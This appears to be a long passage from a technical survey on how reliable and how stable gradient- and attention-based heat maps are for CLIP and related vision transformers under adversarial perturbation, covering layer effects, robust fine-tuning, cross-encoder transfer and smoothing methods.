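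Darcet and colleagues remove the high norms from the patches by training the model with a few extra tokens, called registers. OpenCLIP models have high-norm tokens at both the base and the large size. In a ViT-B/16 trained with registers, these tokens disappeared and zero-shot accuracy held steady (60.1% with registers, 59.9% without). The cleaner maps didn't help locate objects in CLIP, however. With registers, the score of a method that locates objects from the model's features rose from 35.3% to 55.4% on DINOv2 but fell from 38.8% to 37.1% on OpenCLIP.

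*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) traces the high-norm tokens in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 to the feed-forward network of layer 6. The class token's attention concentrates on these tokens afterwards. Fewer than ten neurons seem to be responsible. When Jiang and colleagues copied these neurons' highest activation to a chosen patch and set it to zero everywhere else, both the high norm and the attention moved to that patch. The timing is similar in the larger ViT-L/14, where an example from *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) shows a few tokens receiving a large proportion of the attention from all the others in layers 11 to 13 of 24. Raw attention maps from before and after the middle of the network can therefore look quite different for this reason alone.

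Heat on a high-norm token doesn't show that the pixels in its patch mattered, because the token has lost much of the information about that patch. The map may still describe the encoder's computation correctly, since the class token uses information from the high-norm token.

These tokens also show that a raw attention map can change greatly with little effect on the output. When Jiang and colleagues moved the high norms out of the image and into an added token, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3% for ViT-B/16 and 76.4% for ViT-L/14. The encoder still depends on having the high norms somewhere, since setting the neurons that produce them to zero without moving the activation cut ViT-B/16's accuracy by about 20%. An adversarial perturbation that made the same neurons respond to a different background patch would presumably move the brightest spot on the map with similarly little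 effect on the output.

Chefer's method retains the bright spots, but LeGrad should filter them out if the high-norm tokens behind them respond alike to every prompt, as Bousselham and colleagues argue. The results from DINOv2 raise some doubt about that argument. If these tokens summarise the image in CLIP too, their values might match the correct text quite well, and LeGrad would highlight them. Measuring the gradient at these tokens for several prompts would show whether LeGrad filters them out.

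### Where in the network an attack takes effect

A perturbation is small at the pixels and has to grow through the encoder to change the output. In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) tracked this growth in a ViT-B/16 image classifier. They altered 500 ImageNet photographs so that the final class token of each resembled that of another image. The class tokens of the original and altered photographs stayed very similar through the first three layers, drifted apart over the next six, and separated sharply in the last three. The patch tokens diverged in roughly the same pattern.

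Some of this pattern comes from the experiment's design. The attack optimises the final class token, so the largest change is likely to be near the last layer. The class token also starts the same for every image, so it stays similar in the early layers even for unrelated photographs.

Islam and colleagues came close to comparing gradient-based maps as well. For each patch, they multiplied every neuron's activation by its gradient, much as Grad-CAM does before adding up the channels, and picked the neurons with the largest results. They then measured the share of these neurons that were important only in the altered image. When they picked the top 2% of neurons, this share peaked at 60–70% in the later layers and fell sharply in the last one or two. If heat in CLIP behaved the same way, a last-layer map might be steadier than one from slightly earlier. But they compared neurons rather than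 patches, so their results don't show whether any heat moved.

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares 10,000 pairs of original and attacked images at several layers of a CLIP ViT-B/32. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break a vector down into a small number of active features. The autoencoders receive either the class token or the average of all patch tokens, so the comparison contains no information about location.

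Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, measured how evenly each layer of a ViT-B/16 classifier spreads its raw attention, using the entropy from the section on curvature. They compared ordinary images with blurred or noisy copies, not adversarial ones. The difference in entropy had opposite signs in the early and later layers. Their text is inconsistent about which sign means more concentrated attention, but the reversal does not depend on this. An average over layers could therefore show almost no change even if the early and late layers had both changed considerably.

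Methods that merge the layers, such as rollout, can't show such a reversal. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022) compares rollout maps of original and attacked images in DeiT-S, a small image classifier, and reports average correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 for three attacks. The perturbations were typically less than one step out of 255 per colour value. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) applies Grad-CAM to clean and adversarial images, but only at the last attention block.

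A limited search found no study that compares gradient-based maps of clean and attacked images layer by layer, for CLIP or any other vision transformer. Without such a study, we can't tell whether an attack that changes a last-layer Grad-ECLIP map would also change a Grad-CAM map from layer 8.

### The first layer of adversarially fine-tuned encoders

The most detailed recent work on a single layer compares encoders rather than clean and attacked images. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied FARE and TeCoA, two versions of CLIP trained further on adversarial images to resist attacks. To find out which parts of these encoders provide the resistance, they transplanted parts into standard CLIP one after another, starting at the input. On attacked images from Caltech256, an object dataset, standard CLIP classified none correctly at a perturbation budget of 4/255.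 With FARE's patch embedding, the linear map that turns pixels into tokens, it classified 55.0% correctly. Adding the attention step of FARE's first layer raised this to 80.7%, and the remaining layers contributed little.

Nie and colleagues also found that the class token's raw attention in that first layer follows the outlines and textures of objects in standard CLIP, whereas in FARE it settles on white or blank areas, often in the background. They suggest that such areas are safe to rely on because a small perturbation changes them relatively little.

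They call this attention pattern "input-insensitive", but they measured the output of the attention step, not the map. The outputs for two different photographs had an average cosine similarity of 0.37 in standard CLIP, 0.98 in TeCoA and 0.985 in FARE. The map can change while the output stays the same. If the class token attends to white patches wherever they are, the bright spot moves with the patches, but the token collects nearly identical values.

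Nie and colleagues estimated how much each attention head in the first layer contributes to FARE's accuracy on attacked images. They used Shapley values, which average a head's effect over different combinations of the other heads. The heads that helped most were fixed on pure white regions. A small minority slightly reduced robustness, and their attention was more diffuse and closer to the objects, as in standard CLIP. A map that averages over the heads would hide this difference.

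The Shapley values show which heads matter for robustness, but not whether they matter because of where they attend. Nie and colleagues nonetheless present the values as causal evidence that attending to blank areas instead of textures makes the encoder robust. Testing this would require redirecting a helpful head's attention away from the blank areas and checking whether robustness falls.

Another of their experiments suggests that first-layer attention has little effect on CLIP's predictions. They replaced the output of the first attention step in standard CLIP with a fixed set of vectors, the same for every image, and filtered out the finest detail in the images. Average accuracy on clean images from 16 datasets fell only from 69.8% to about 65%. The first layer's attention weights couldn't affect the result in this altered encoder, because the patches reached the later layers only through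 the residual connection. A change in a first-layer attention map is therefore poor evidence that the model relies on something new.

Researchers disagree about which of CLIP's layers adversarial fine-tuning changes most. Nie and colleagues compared layers using centered kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two layers arrange the same set of images, and found that the first layer of the robust encoders resembled no layer of standard CLIP. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) uses the same measure but finds the sharpest departure from the original encoder in layers 4 to 8, especially in models trained against larger perturbations.

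On their own, the first-layer maps of FARE that Nie and colleagues examined suggest that adversarial training draws attention away from objects, but last-layer maps can suggest the opposite. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022) shows last-layer attention maps of DeiT-S with and without adversarial training. In the ordinary model, the heads' maps are mostly sparse and similar to each other, while in the adversarially trained one, different heads respond to different objects and parts of the image. Because FARE and DeiT-S are different models, the layer may not be the whole explanation.

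## How the choice of encoder changes the map

Two encoders can produce different heat maps for the same unperturbed image. As the layer profiles of ViT-L/14 showed, models with the same architecture can have their strongest signal in different layers if they were trained on different data. Interpreting an attention shift in an attacked image therefore requires knowing how much encoders disagree on clean images. It also helps to know whether a perturbation made for one encoder changes the maps of others.

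### Standard and adversarially trained CLIP

*Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* measures how much the heat maps differ between encoders on clean photographs. It compares standard CLIP with the adversarially trained TeCoA and FARE, each trained at two perturbation budgets (FARE-4 was trained at 4/255). All five encoders are ViT-L/14 models, so the architecture and patch grid can't explain differences between their maps.

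The maps explain an unusual output, though. Volunteers looked at photographs while a scanner recorded their brain activity by functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). For each person and each encoder, the researchers trained a linear decoder to predict the photograph's image embedding from the recording. The maps explain the cosine similarity between this prediction and the real embedding,

$$F(b,x)=d(b)\cdot\phi(x),$$

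where $b$ is the brain recording, $x$ the photograph, $d$ the decoder and $\phi$ the encoder, with both vectors scaled to length one. The maps use neither text nor gradients. To score a pixel, the researchers hide a square around it and record how far $F$ falls. They do this with six sizes of square, from 3 to 65 pixels wide, and add up the results.

The table compares each encoder's maps with those of standard CLIP. The ranges cover the averages for four people, who all saw the same 982 test photographs.

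| Encoder | Spearman | Overlap of top 1% of pixels | Overlap of top 20% of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE-2 | 0.41–0.43 | 0.08–0.09 | 0.30–0.31 |
| FARE-4 | 0.33–0.35 | 0.05–0.07 | 0.26–0.28 |
| TeCoA-2 | 0.27–0.28 | 0.04 | 0.24–0.25 |
| TeCoA-4 | 0.25–0.27 | 0.03–0.04 | 0.23–0.24 |
| Two random maps | 0 | 0.005 | 0.11 |

An overlap of 0.30 means the maps share about 46% of their top pixels, compared with 20% by chance. Agreement varies greatly between photographs. For TeCoA-2, the correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.33, which is larger than its mean, so the two encoders' maps must be unrelated or opposed for many images.

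The researchers conclude that adversarial training makes the encoder rely on different image features. The ranking of the four encoders by how closely their maps agree with standard CLIP's supports this conclusion. FARE's training keeps the embedding of an attacked image close to the one standard CLIP gives the clean image, while TeCoA's training uses text labels. We would therefore expect FARE to stay more like CLIP, and its maps do agree more with CLIP's. For both kinds of training, the larger perturbation budget lowers the agreement. The ranking is the same for all four people.

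The size of the disagreement is harder to interpret because each encoder has its own decoder. Two decoders can make different errors, and a map of $F$ depends on the decoder's prediction as well as on the encoder. The published comparisons all compare encoders for the same person. Comparing two people's maps for standard CLIP would show how much the decoder alone can change a map.

The maps are also very flat. Their entropy is about 99% of the maximum for every encoder, so small differences in heat determine which pixels count as the top 1%. Gradient-based maps of a text match could agree more or less across encoders than these maps do.

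### The same method on larger models

Model size can also affect how well a method works. Bousselham and colleagues tested several methods on OpenCLIP models of increasing size, from ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14, which has 2.5 billion parameters. The first three columns of numbers in the table give the overlap with labelled points in OpenImages. The last four give the score on the pixel-removal test, which is the average accuracy when the least important pixels are removed first minus the average when the most important are removed first, so higher is better.

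| Method | Overlap, B/16 | Overlap, L/14 | Overlap, H/14 | Removal, B/16 | Removal, L/14 | Removal, H/14 | Removal, bigG/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeGrad | 48.4 | 47.7 | 46.5 | 38.3 | 39.3 | 43.5 | 44.4 |
| TextSpan | 9.4 | 21.7 | 23.7 | 38.6 | 38.3 | 42.8 | 43.9 |
| Chefer's method | 5.9 | 2.5 | 9.5 | 31.6 | 30.2 | 30.4 | 29.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 8.7 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 22.4 | 24.4 | 4.6 | −15.3 |
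| Rollout | 8.8 | 6.9 | 5.8 | 21.3 | 11.0 | 16.5 | −10.3 |

Grad-CAM's overlap falls from 8.7 on ViT-B/16 to 2.5 on ViT-H/14, while LeGrad's stays near 47. But lower overlap doesn't always mean a less faithful map. From ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14, Grad-CAM loses two-thirds of its overlap yet does slightly better in the removal test. The fixed threshold of 0.5 may again partly explain this mismatch.

On ViT-bigG/14, Grad-CAM's score is negative, which means the model stays more accurate after losing the pixels Grad-CAM ranks highest than after losing those it ranks lowest. The maps are close to backwards, at least on this test. The choice of layer may be the cause. Bousselham and colleagues searched for Grad-CAM's best layer in the OpenImages test, but the best layer may differ for another model size or test.

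These results concern location and faithfulness, not stability, but they show how a comparison between encoders can mislead. If Grad-CAM highlights a dog in ViT-B/16 and the grass in ViT-bigG/14, the larger model is not necessarily using the grass. LeGrad and TextSpan are safer for comparing these models because their removal scores change little with model size.

Even LeGrad's overlap drops on a different kind of encoder. Its overlap on SigLIP-B/16 is 25.4, about half its value on the OpenCLIP model with the same size and patch grid. Grad-CAM is second on SigLIP-B/16, with 7.0.

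### Sensitivity across architectures

*Does Explainability Transfer?*, a benchmark from August 2026, asks how stable the same methods are on different image classifiers. It uses maximum sensitivity, estimated from three random perturbations for each of 1,000 photographs. Two methods stand out:

- Grad-CAM++ scores 17.2 on ViT-B/16 and 0.19 on ResNet-50, a convolutional network. It differs from Grad-CAM in giving each location its own weight, which it computes from second and third derivatives.
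- VarGrad scores 73.5 on Swin-B, a transformer that limits attention to small windows, and 0.86 on PVT-v2, another transformer. It adds noise to the image several times and maps the variance of the pixel gradients.

According to the benchmark, a few images can dominate such averages. To check this, its researchers reran Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on 100 photographs and recorded every score.

| Method and classifier | Mean, 1,000 images | Mean, 100 images | Median, 100 images | Worst image |
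|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++, ResNet-50 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| Grad-CAM++, Swin-B | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.6 |
| Grad-CAM++, ViT-B/16 | 17.2 | 18.1 | 2.03 | 523 |
| Grad-CAM++, EfficientViT-B1 | 1.17 | 276 | 0.71 | about 23,000 |
| Grad-CAM, ResNet-50 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.26 | not given |
| Grad-CAM, ViT-B/16 | 1.94 | 0.27 | 0.24 | not given |

Grad-CAM++ is about 90 times as sensitive on ViT-B/16 as on ResNet-50 when measured by the mean, but about 11 times when measured by the median. A single photograph contributes nearly a third of the mean for ViT-B/16 in the repeat run, and almost all of the mean for EfficientViT-B1. The paper also recommends the median for VarGrad on Swin-B, but its table of medians covers only Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, so VarGrad's mean of 73.5 on Swin-B may come from a handful of images.

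The largest scores also can't measure how far heat moved across the image. The distance between two 224×224-pixel maps with values from 0 to 1 is at most 224, so a score of 523 or 23,000 must come from unscaled values or from division by a small number. Such a score indicates a numerical breakdown in the map.

The benchmark traces this breakdown to the denominator in the formula for Grad-CAM++'s weights, which adds a second-derivative term to a sum of third-derivative terms over all locations. With global attention, every patch influences the output through the same softmax, so many terms of different sign can cancel and bring the denominator close to zero. With windowed attention, fewer terms enter the sum, and on Swin-B the two methods are almost equally stable. CLIP's vision transformers use global attention, so Grad-CAM++ may well fail on them for the same reason, although the benchmark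 doesn't include CLIP.

The results for ordinary Grad-CAM are more worrying, because whether it is less stable on a transformer depends on which program computed the map. In the main results, Grad-CAM is seven times as sensitive on ViT-B/16 as on ResNet-50. In the repeat run, which used the researchers' own code instead of a standard library, it is slightly more stable on ViT-B/16. The researchers attribute the change to the software and the choice of layer, although they describe both versions as reading from the same point in the last layer.

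The benchmark also ranks the methods by how often a map's highest point falls within a box around the object. Rankings from different classifiers have a correlation of only 0.35 on average. The classifiers range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so differences in size could explain some of the disagreement. A method that was stable or accurate on one encoder in an earlier study still needs to be tested on another.

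### Attacking one encoder and explaining another

A perturbation comes from one encoder's gradients, but any encoder that accepts the image can produce the heat map. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour used X-Shift, their attack on patch–text similarity maps, to make perturbations for each of three CLIP models, then computed similarity maps of the perturbed images with all three. The table gives the top-k overlap between the clean and attacked maps, with the share of top patches that stayed in the top k in brackets.

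| Attacked encoder | Map from ViT-B/16 | Map from ViT-B/32 | Map from ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.44 (61%) | 0.71 (83%) | 0.68 (81%) |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.59 (74%) | 0.58 (73%) | 0.63 (77%) |
| ViT-L/14 | 0.78 (88%) | 0.86 (92%) | 0.47 (64%) |

Each encoder's map changed most when that encoder was attacked. The average overlap is 0.50 when the attacked encoder also produces the map and 0.71 when a different encoder does. Babadi and Karimipour describe the shifts as "model-invariant", but judging by the table, much of the effect seems specific to the attacked encoder. However, perturbations made for ViT-B/32 changed ViT-B/16's map almost as much as ViT-B/32's own.

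An effect that appears in only one encoder can still be real. If an attack makes ViT-B/16 rely on the background, there is no reason to expect the same of ViT-L/14. The comparison can rule out a change in the picture that any encoder would detect, such as a faint second object, because that would move the maps of all three.

The paper doesn't report the overlap under random noise, so we don't know how much of the change in the other encoders' maps comes from the attack. If noise of the same size also left an overlap of about 0.7, the perturbations wouldn't transfer in any useful sense, whereas an overlap of 0.95 would mean they transfer quite well.

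The text also describes the overlaps as means but doesn't give the number of images. Five of the nine values match what a single pair of maps would give if $k$ were a quarter of the patches. For ViT-B/16's own map, for example, 30 shared patches out of 49 give 30/68, or 0.441. At least some cells may therefore describe a single photograph, although the other four values don't fit this pattern.

The patch grids differ as well. Babadi and Karimipour write that CLIP gives a 7×7 grid, but among these models that is true only of ViT-B/32. A coarse grid can hide a movement that a finer one reveals. Suppose the heat forms a square 64 pixels wide, aligned with the patches, and each patch's heat is the fraction of it that the square covers. If the square moves 12 pixels to the right:

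- ViT-B/16 had 16 hot patches in four columns. One column drops out of the top 16 and another comes in, which leaves an overlap of 12/20, or 0.6.
- ViT-B/32 had four hot patches in two columns. The same four stay on top, so the overlap is 1.

This may partly explain why ViT-B/32 kept more of its top patches under its own attack than the other two models did.

Because these are similarity maps, the overlap also needn't follow the match score. Perturbations made for ViT-L/14 rotated ViT-B/32's image embedding by about 23°, but the map for ViT-B/32 kept 92% of its top patches. Perturbations made for ViT-B/32 rotated ViT-B/16's embedding by only about 7°, but the map for ViT-B/16 lost a quarter of its top patches. With so few images, both results could be due to chance, but they are possible in a class-token model because its final patch outputs don't enter the score. A gradient-based map might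 behave differently in either case.

All three encoders are official CLIP models trained on the same data with the same objective, so a perturbation that transfers between them could still fail on SigLIP or an OpenCLIP model.

### When a new encoder needs a new method

SigLIP heat maps are difficult to compare with CLIP's because they are often calculated differently. CLIP gathers information from the patches into its class token layer by layer, while SigLIP pools the patch tokens only after the last layer.

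Bousselham and colleagues had to adapt most of the methods they compared to SigLIP's attention pooling module. LeGrad's SigLIP variant, the raw attention map and AttentionCAM all use the pooling module's attention. Chefer's method treats the module as an extra decoding layer and leaves out the identity term there, since the module has no residual connection. They did not change rollout, although it relies on the class token's row and SigLIP has no class token.

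Each adaptation is reasonable, but together they make "LeGrad on CLIP" and "LeGrad on SigLIP" measure different things. The halved overlap on OpenImages could come from SigLIP, the adapted method, or both. Similarly, if an attack changes SigLIP's map more than CLIP's, the reason may be that the pooling module's attention is more sensitive than the attention inside the layers.

DINOv2 has no text encoder, so it has no image-text match score to differentiate. A gradient-based map needs some other number, such as the output of a classifier trained on top of DINOv2 or the similarity to a second image. A difference between a CLIP map for "dog" and a DINOv2 map for a dog classifier therefore reflects differences in the method and the question as well as the model.

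In *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control*, Sharma, Niu and colleagues (2026) compare maps from SigLIP, DINOv2 and their own encoder for robots. They compute each map with the encoder's "natural query mechanism" and conclude that only their encoder focuses on the hands and objects that matter for manipulation. Their encoder pools patches by first using words from the instruction as queries, then combining the results with a learned query. SigLIP's pooling query, however, is the same for every image and text. If the maps use these queries, an instruction that mentions a cup can direct heat to the cup in their encoder but not in SigLIP. The maps would then reflect how each encoder pools its patches as well as what it has learned about hands. Their robot trials are much stronger evidence for their encoder, which succeeded 76% of the time on average, compared with 43% for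 the best alternative.

Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing encoders with the same design, such as CLIP, FARE and TeCoA, or by using a method that needs only the encoder's output. One such method, hiding parts of the image, works on CLIP, SigLIP and a convolutional network, but it is slow. Computing the maps for *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* took four to five days per person on one H100 graphics card, or about seven minutes per photograph.

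### A crossed test

Researchers need to vary the encoder, the layer and the method on the same images to find out whether an apparent attention shift depends on any of them. Each of the studies above does part of this. Babadi and Karimipour varied the attacked and explaining encoders but measured only similarity maps, without noise. Calixto's thesis measured nine methods on a single CLIP model. *Does Explainability Transfer?* varied both methods and architectures but used random perturbations and image classifiers.

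A full test would use photographs that all the encoders classify correctly. For each attacked encoder, researchers would make one perturbation per photograph with a fixed budget, such as 4/255. They would then compute maps of the clean photograph, the perturbed photograph and several versions with random noise of the same size, for every explaining encoder, layer and method, always with the same text. They would calculate the relative shift, the measure from the section on comparing maps, separately for each combination.

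The noise overlap in that measure doesn't depend on the attacked encoder, because the noise is the same whichever encoder the attacker chose. But it needs a separate value for each explaining encoder, layer and method. The benchmark's results show that a method can be steady on one network and erratic on another, and a shared noise baseline would make that difference look like an effect of the attack.

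Maps from encoders with different patch grids need a common grid, for example by averaging each 2×2 block of ViT-B/16's map to match ViT-B/32's. Methods that use random numbers need a different seed for each repeat run. *Does Explainability Transfer?* uses a fixed seed, which could explain why RISE is among the steadiest methods there, while RISE maps in Calixto's thesis agreed no better than chance. If noise changes a map almost as much as switching to an unrelated photograph does, the denominator of the relative shift is close to zero and the result means little, so it is better to report the overlaps themselves.

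Each photograph would need 135 maps. Three attacked encoders, three explaining encoders, three layers and three methods give 81 maps of its attacked versions, and one clean and one noisy version add 27 each. Computing the maps for 1,000 photographs would take under two hours at the speed Bousselham and colleagues measured for Chefer's method on ViT-B/16, and Chefer's method is much slower than LeGrad.

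The test also needs a check that doesn't rely on heat maps. One option is to hide the area that became hot after the attack in both the clean and the attacked photograph, and record how far each match score falls. If the model now relies on that area, the score should fall more in the attacked photograph. Hiding the area also removes the perturbation there, which can change the score by itself. A second run should therefore restore the area's original pixels instead, to separate the two effects.

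These numbers are invented to show how the results could look. The first four columns of numbers are relative shifts, where 0 means the map moved no more than it does under noise and 1 means it changed as much as if it came from an unrelated photograph. The last column shows how much the match score falls when the newly hot area is hidden, after allowing for the perturbation that hiding it removes.

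| Invented case | Attacked encoder, LeGrad, last layer | Attacked encoder, LeGrad, earlier layer | Attacked encoder, Chefer's method | Other encoder, LeGrad, last layer | Fall in score, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.01 → 0.05 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 → 0.01 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.01 → 0.05 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.01 → 0.01 |

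Case A indicates a change in the attacked encoder's behavior. The map moves in both layers and with both methods, and the encoder now loses more when the newly highlighted area is removed. The other encoder's map stays in place, as we would expect if the attack exploited a weakness specific to the attacked encoder.

Case B indicates a changed measurement, because the shift appears with one method at one layer and the newly highlighted area matters no more to the score than it did before. A paper that published only the first column would report the same attention shift for both cases.

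In case C, the other encoder's map moves too. The perturbation may have added something to the image that both encoders detect, or the encoders may share a weakness because they had similar training. Repeating the test with an encoder trained on different data would help distinguish these two explanations.

Case D is the hardest to recognise without the last column, because all the maps from the attacked encoder agree, yet hiding the area they highlight has no extra effect. Gradient-based methods can make the same mistake because they rely on similar information. In the last layer, LeGrad, Chefer's method and Grad-ECLIP all depend on how the score changes when the class token attends more to a patch. If an attack distorts that response, all three maps can highlight the same wrong area. Agreement between LeGrad and a method that hides parts of the image would therefore be better evidence than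 agreement between LeGrad and Chefer's method.

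## Methods for making maps more stable

Researchers can make heat maps more stable by averaging an encoder's maps over many noisy copies of the image, or by training the encoder so that its maps change less. Averaging works on any encoder without changing it, but each map takes more computation. Training produces a new encoder, whose maps can't explain the original encoder's predictions.

### Averaging over noisy copies

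SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues proposed in 2017, adds random noise to the image $m$ times, computes a map each time and takes the average:

$$\bar H(x)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}H(x+z_j),\qquad z_j\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each colour value. If $H$ is the plain gradient of the match score with respect to the pixels, the average approximates the gradient of a smoothed score, the one CLIP gives on average to noisy copies of the image. This isn't true of Grad-ECLIP or Chefer's method, which clip negative values and multiply by spatial weights before the averaging.

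Averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image removes fluctuations in the score that are narrower than the noise. For example, suppose an image has two pixels, $x$ and $y$, and the score is $S=x+0.02\sin(100y)$. The gradient is $(1,\,2\cos 100y)$, so moving $y$ from 0 to 0.031 changes the gradient for $y$ from 2 to about −2 while barely changing the score. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma=0.03$, the averaged gradient for $y$ stays between about −0.02 and 0.02. Averaging doesn't help with the earlier example, $S=x+20y^2$, because the curvature is the same everywhere, so the noise cancels out and leaves the gradient unchanged.

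Averaging also makes a guarantee possible. In 2019, Levine, Singla and Feizi, in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, extended a result about noise-averaged classifiers to the top-k overlap of heat maps. It requires Gaussian noise and maps whose values lie between 0 and 1 before averaging. Let $p_i$ be the average value of patch $i$ and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the normal distribution function. If the perturbation has a total length of at most $\rho$ (the square root of the sum of its squared changes), $\Phi^{-1}(p_i)$ can't move by more than $\rho/\sigma$. Patch $i$ therefore stays ahead of patch $j$ if

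$$\Phi^{-1}(p_i)-\Phi^{-1}(p_j)>\frac{2\rho}{\sigma}.$$

Ranking the patches by average heat extends the result from pairs of patches to the overlap. At least $r$ of the top $k$ patches stay in the top $k$ if the inequality holds between the patches ranked $r$ and $2k-r+1$. If fewer than $r$ stayed, at least one of the first $r$ would drop out and more than $k-r$ newcomers would come in. Only $k-r$ patches lie between ranks $k$ and $2k-r+1$, so at least one newcomer would come from rank $2k-r+1$ or lower. It would have to overtake one of the first $r$ patches, which the inequality rules out. For four patches with averages of 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 and $k=2$, at least one of the top two stays if $\rho<0.84\sigma$, and both stay if $\rho<0.39\sigma$.

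This guarantee is too weak to help at the usual attack budgets. Even if one patch averages 0.99 and the other 0.01, the perturbation's length $\rho$ must be below $2.3\sigma$. With $\sigma=0.15$ on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which already makes the image very grainy, the limit is 0.35. A perturbation that changes every colour value by 4/255 has a length of 6.1. One of length 0.35, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by less than a quarter of 1/255. The averaged map may be much steadier in practice than the guarantee implies, but only an attack on the averaged map can show that. The guarantee also holds only with high probability, because the averages are estimated from a finite number of copies.

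Computing time grows with the number of copies. At the speed Zhao and colleagues measured, using 50 copies increases the time for a Grad-ECLIP map from 0.017 seconds to about 0.85 seconds. With Chefer's method, it would increase the time for the crossed test in the previous section from under two hours to nearly four days.

When an image is adversarial, averaging the maps of its noisy copies can also hide a real change in what the model uses. Some perturbations work only at exact pixel values, so noise breaks them. The encoder then gives the noisy copies the original label, and their maps look like the clean image's map, even though the encoder still misclassifies the attacked image.

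### Adversarial fine-tuning without the text encoder

Adversarial training perturbs images and teaches the network to give them the same output as the clean originals. Its effect on heat maps was first seen in image classifiers, where several papers, including *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2020), found that networks trained this way had cleaner gradient maps, with less heat on irrelevant features. In 2023, Ganz and Elad showed with CLIPAG that the same happens in CLIP. After adversarial fine-tuning, the pixel gradients formed shapes that people could recognise, and following these gradients could produce images from text.

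FARE and TeCoA fine-tune CLIP for robustness. Gong, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Visual Interpretability of CLIP via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, do something very similar in order to improve the maps. Their starting point is an objective that uses a caption. For an image $x$ and a caption with embedding $t$, they look for the perturbation $\delta$ that changes the match score most, and train the encoder to undo the change:

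$$\min_\theta\,\max_\delta\;\tfrac12\big(t\cdot\bar f_\theta(x+\delta)-t\cdot f_0(x)\big)^2-h(\delta).$$

Here $f_0$ is the original image encoder, $\bar f_\theta$ is the new one averaged over a little random noise, and $h$ is a penalty on large perturbations. Because $t$ has length one, the difference between the two scores can't exceed the distance between the two image embeddings:

$$\big|t\cdot\bar f_\theta(x+\delta)-t\cdot f_0(x)\big|\le\lVert\bar f_\theta(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\rVert .$$

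Gong and colleagues instead minimise the right-hand side, which is an upper bound. The bound does not include the caption, so they can train on images alone, and the new encoder still works with CLIP's text encoder. This objective is also stricter than the original one, since it protects the image's match with every possible text.

The penalty $h(\delta)$ is meant to make the gradient maps sparse. It equals $\frac{\eta}{2\epsilon}\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ if no colour value changes by more than $\epsilon$, and is infinite otherwise. If the score were linear in the perturbation $\delta$, maximising over $\delta$ would be the same as adding a penalty on the SmoothGrad gradient. The gradient penalty is quadratic for entries below $\eta$ and linear above, like the absolute value. Statisticians use such penalties to push many small numbers towards zero while leaving a few large ones, so training should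 favour an encoder whose score depends on few pixels.

Their theorem on the accuracy of this linear approximation bounds the relative error in the best perturbation by $5/(2\mu\sigma^2)$, where $\mu=\eta/\epsilon$. The main experiments use $\eta=\sigma=1/255$ and $\epsilon=4/255$, which makes the bound about 650,000, too large to show that the approximation is accurate. The theory therefore suggests why the maps might become sparse, but the evidence that they do has to come from the experiments.

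Gong and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on ImageNet for two epochs and tested the maps on 12,419 images with outlined objects. "Simple gradient" means the gradient with respect to the pixels.

| Map | Highest point on the object (%) | Share of heat on the object (%) | Average precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | 25.8 → 71.2 | 31.3 → 54.0 | 34.5 → 59.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 51.0 → 74.0 | 43.7 → 63.8 | 49.2 → 62.3 |
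| Grad-ECLIP | 86.6 → 87.4 | 60.5 → 62.8 | 76.8 → 78.3 |

Fine-tuning greatly improves the simple gradient and Grad-CAM, but Grad-ECLIP hardly gains because it already located the objects well on the original encoder. Gong and colleagues measured these three methods but show only example pictures for M2IB and rollout. They conclude that the improvement doesn't depend on the explanation method, which seems right about its direction in the three measured methods but not about its size.

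The table is about location. Their one test of stability adds Gaussian noise to the images and compares Grad-CAM maps by structural similarity (SSIM).

| Standard deviation of the noise | Original CLIP | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 91.2% | 99.99% |
| 5/255 | 77.6% | 99.8% |
| 9/255 | 70.6% | 98.6% |

This is a large difference, though SSIM probably exaggerates it. Gong and colleagues describe the fine-tuned maps as sparser, and the dark areas in sparse maps raise SSIM. They also used random noise and didn't attack the maps, so we don't know whether the new encoder's maps resist a perturbation optimised to change them.

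### What the fine-tuning costs

Gong and colleagues report the accuracy of ViT-L/14 on 13 datasets not used for fine-tuning, alongside results for FARE trained with the same perturbation budgets. The attack uses the first two parts of AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy, Gong and colleagues | Clean accuracy, FARE | Attacked accuracy, Gong and colleagues | Attacked accuracy, FARE |
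|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 72.95% | 72.95% | 0% | 0% |
| 1/255 | 70.11% | 70.10% | 7.12% | 7.44% |
| 2/255 | 67.06% | 67.04% | 21.46% | 20.44% |
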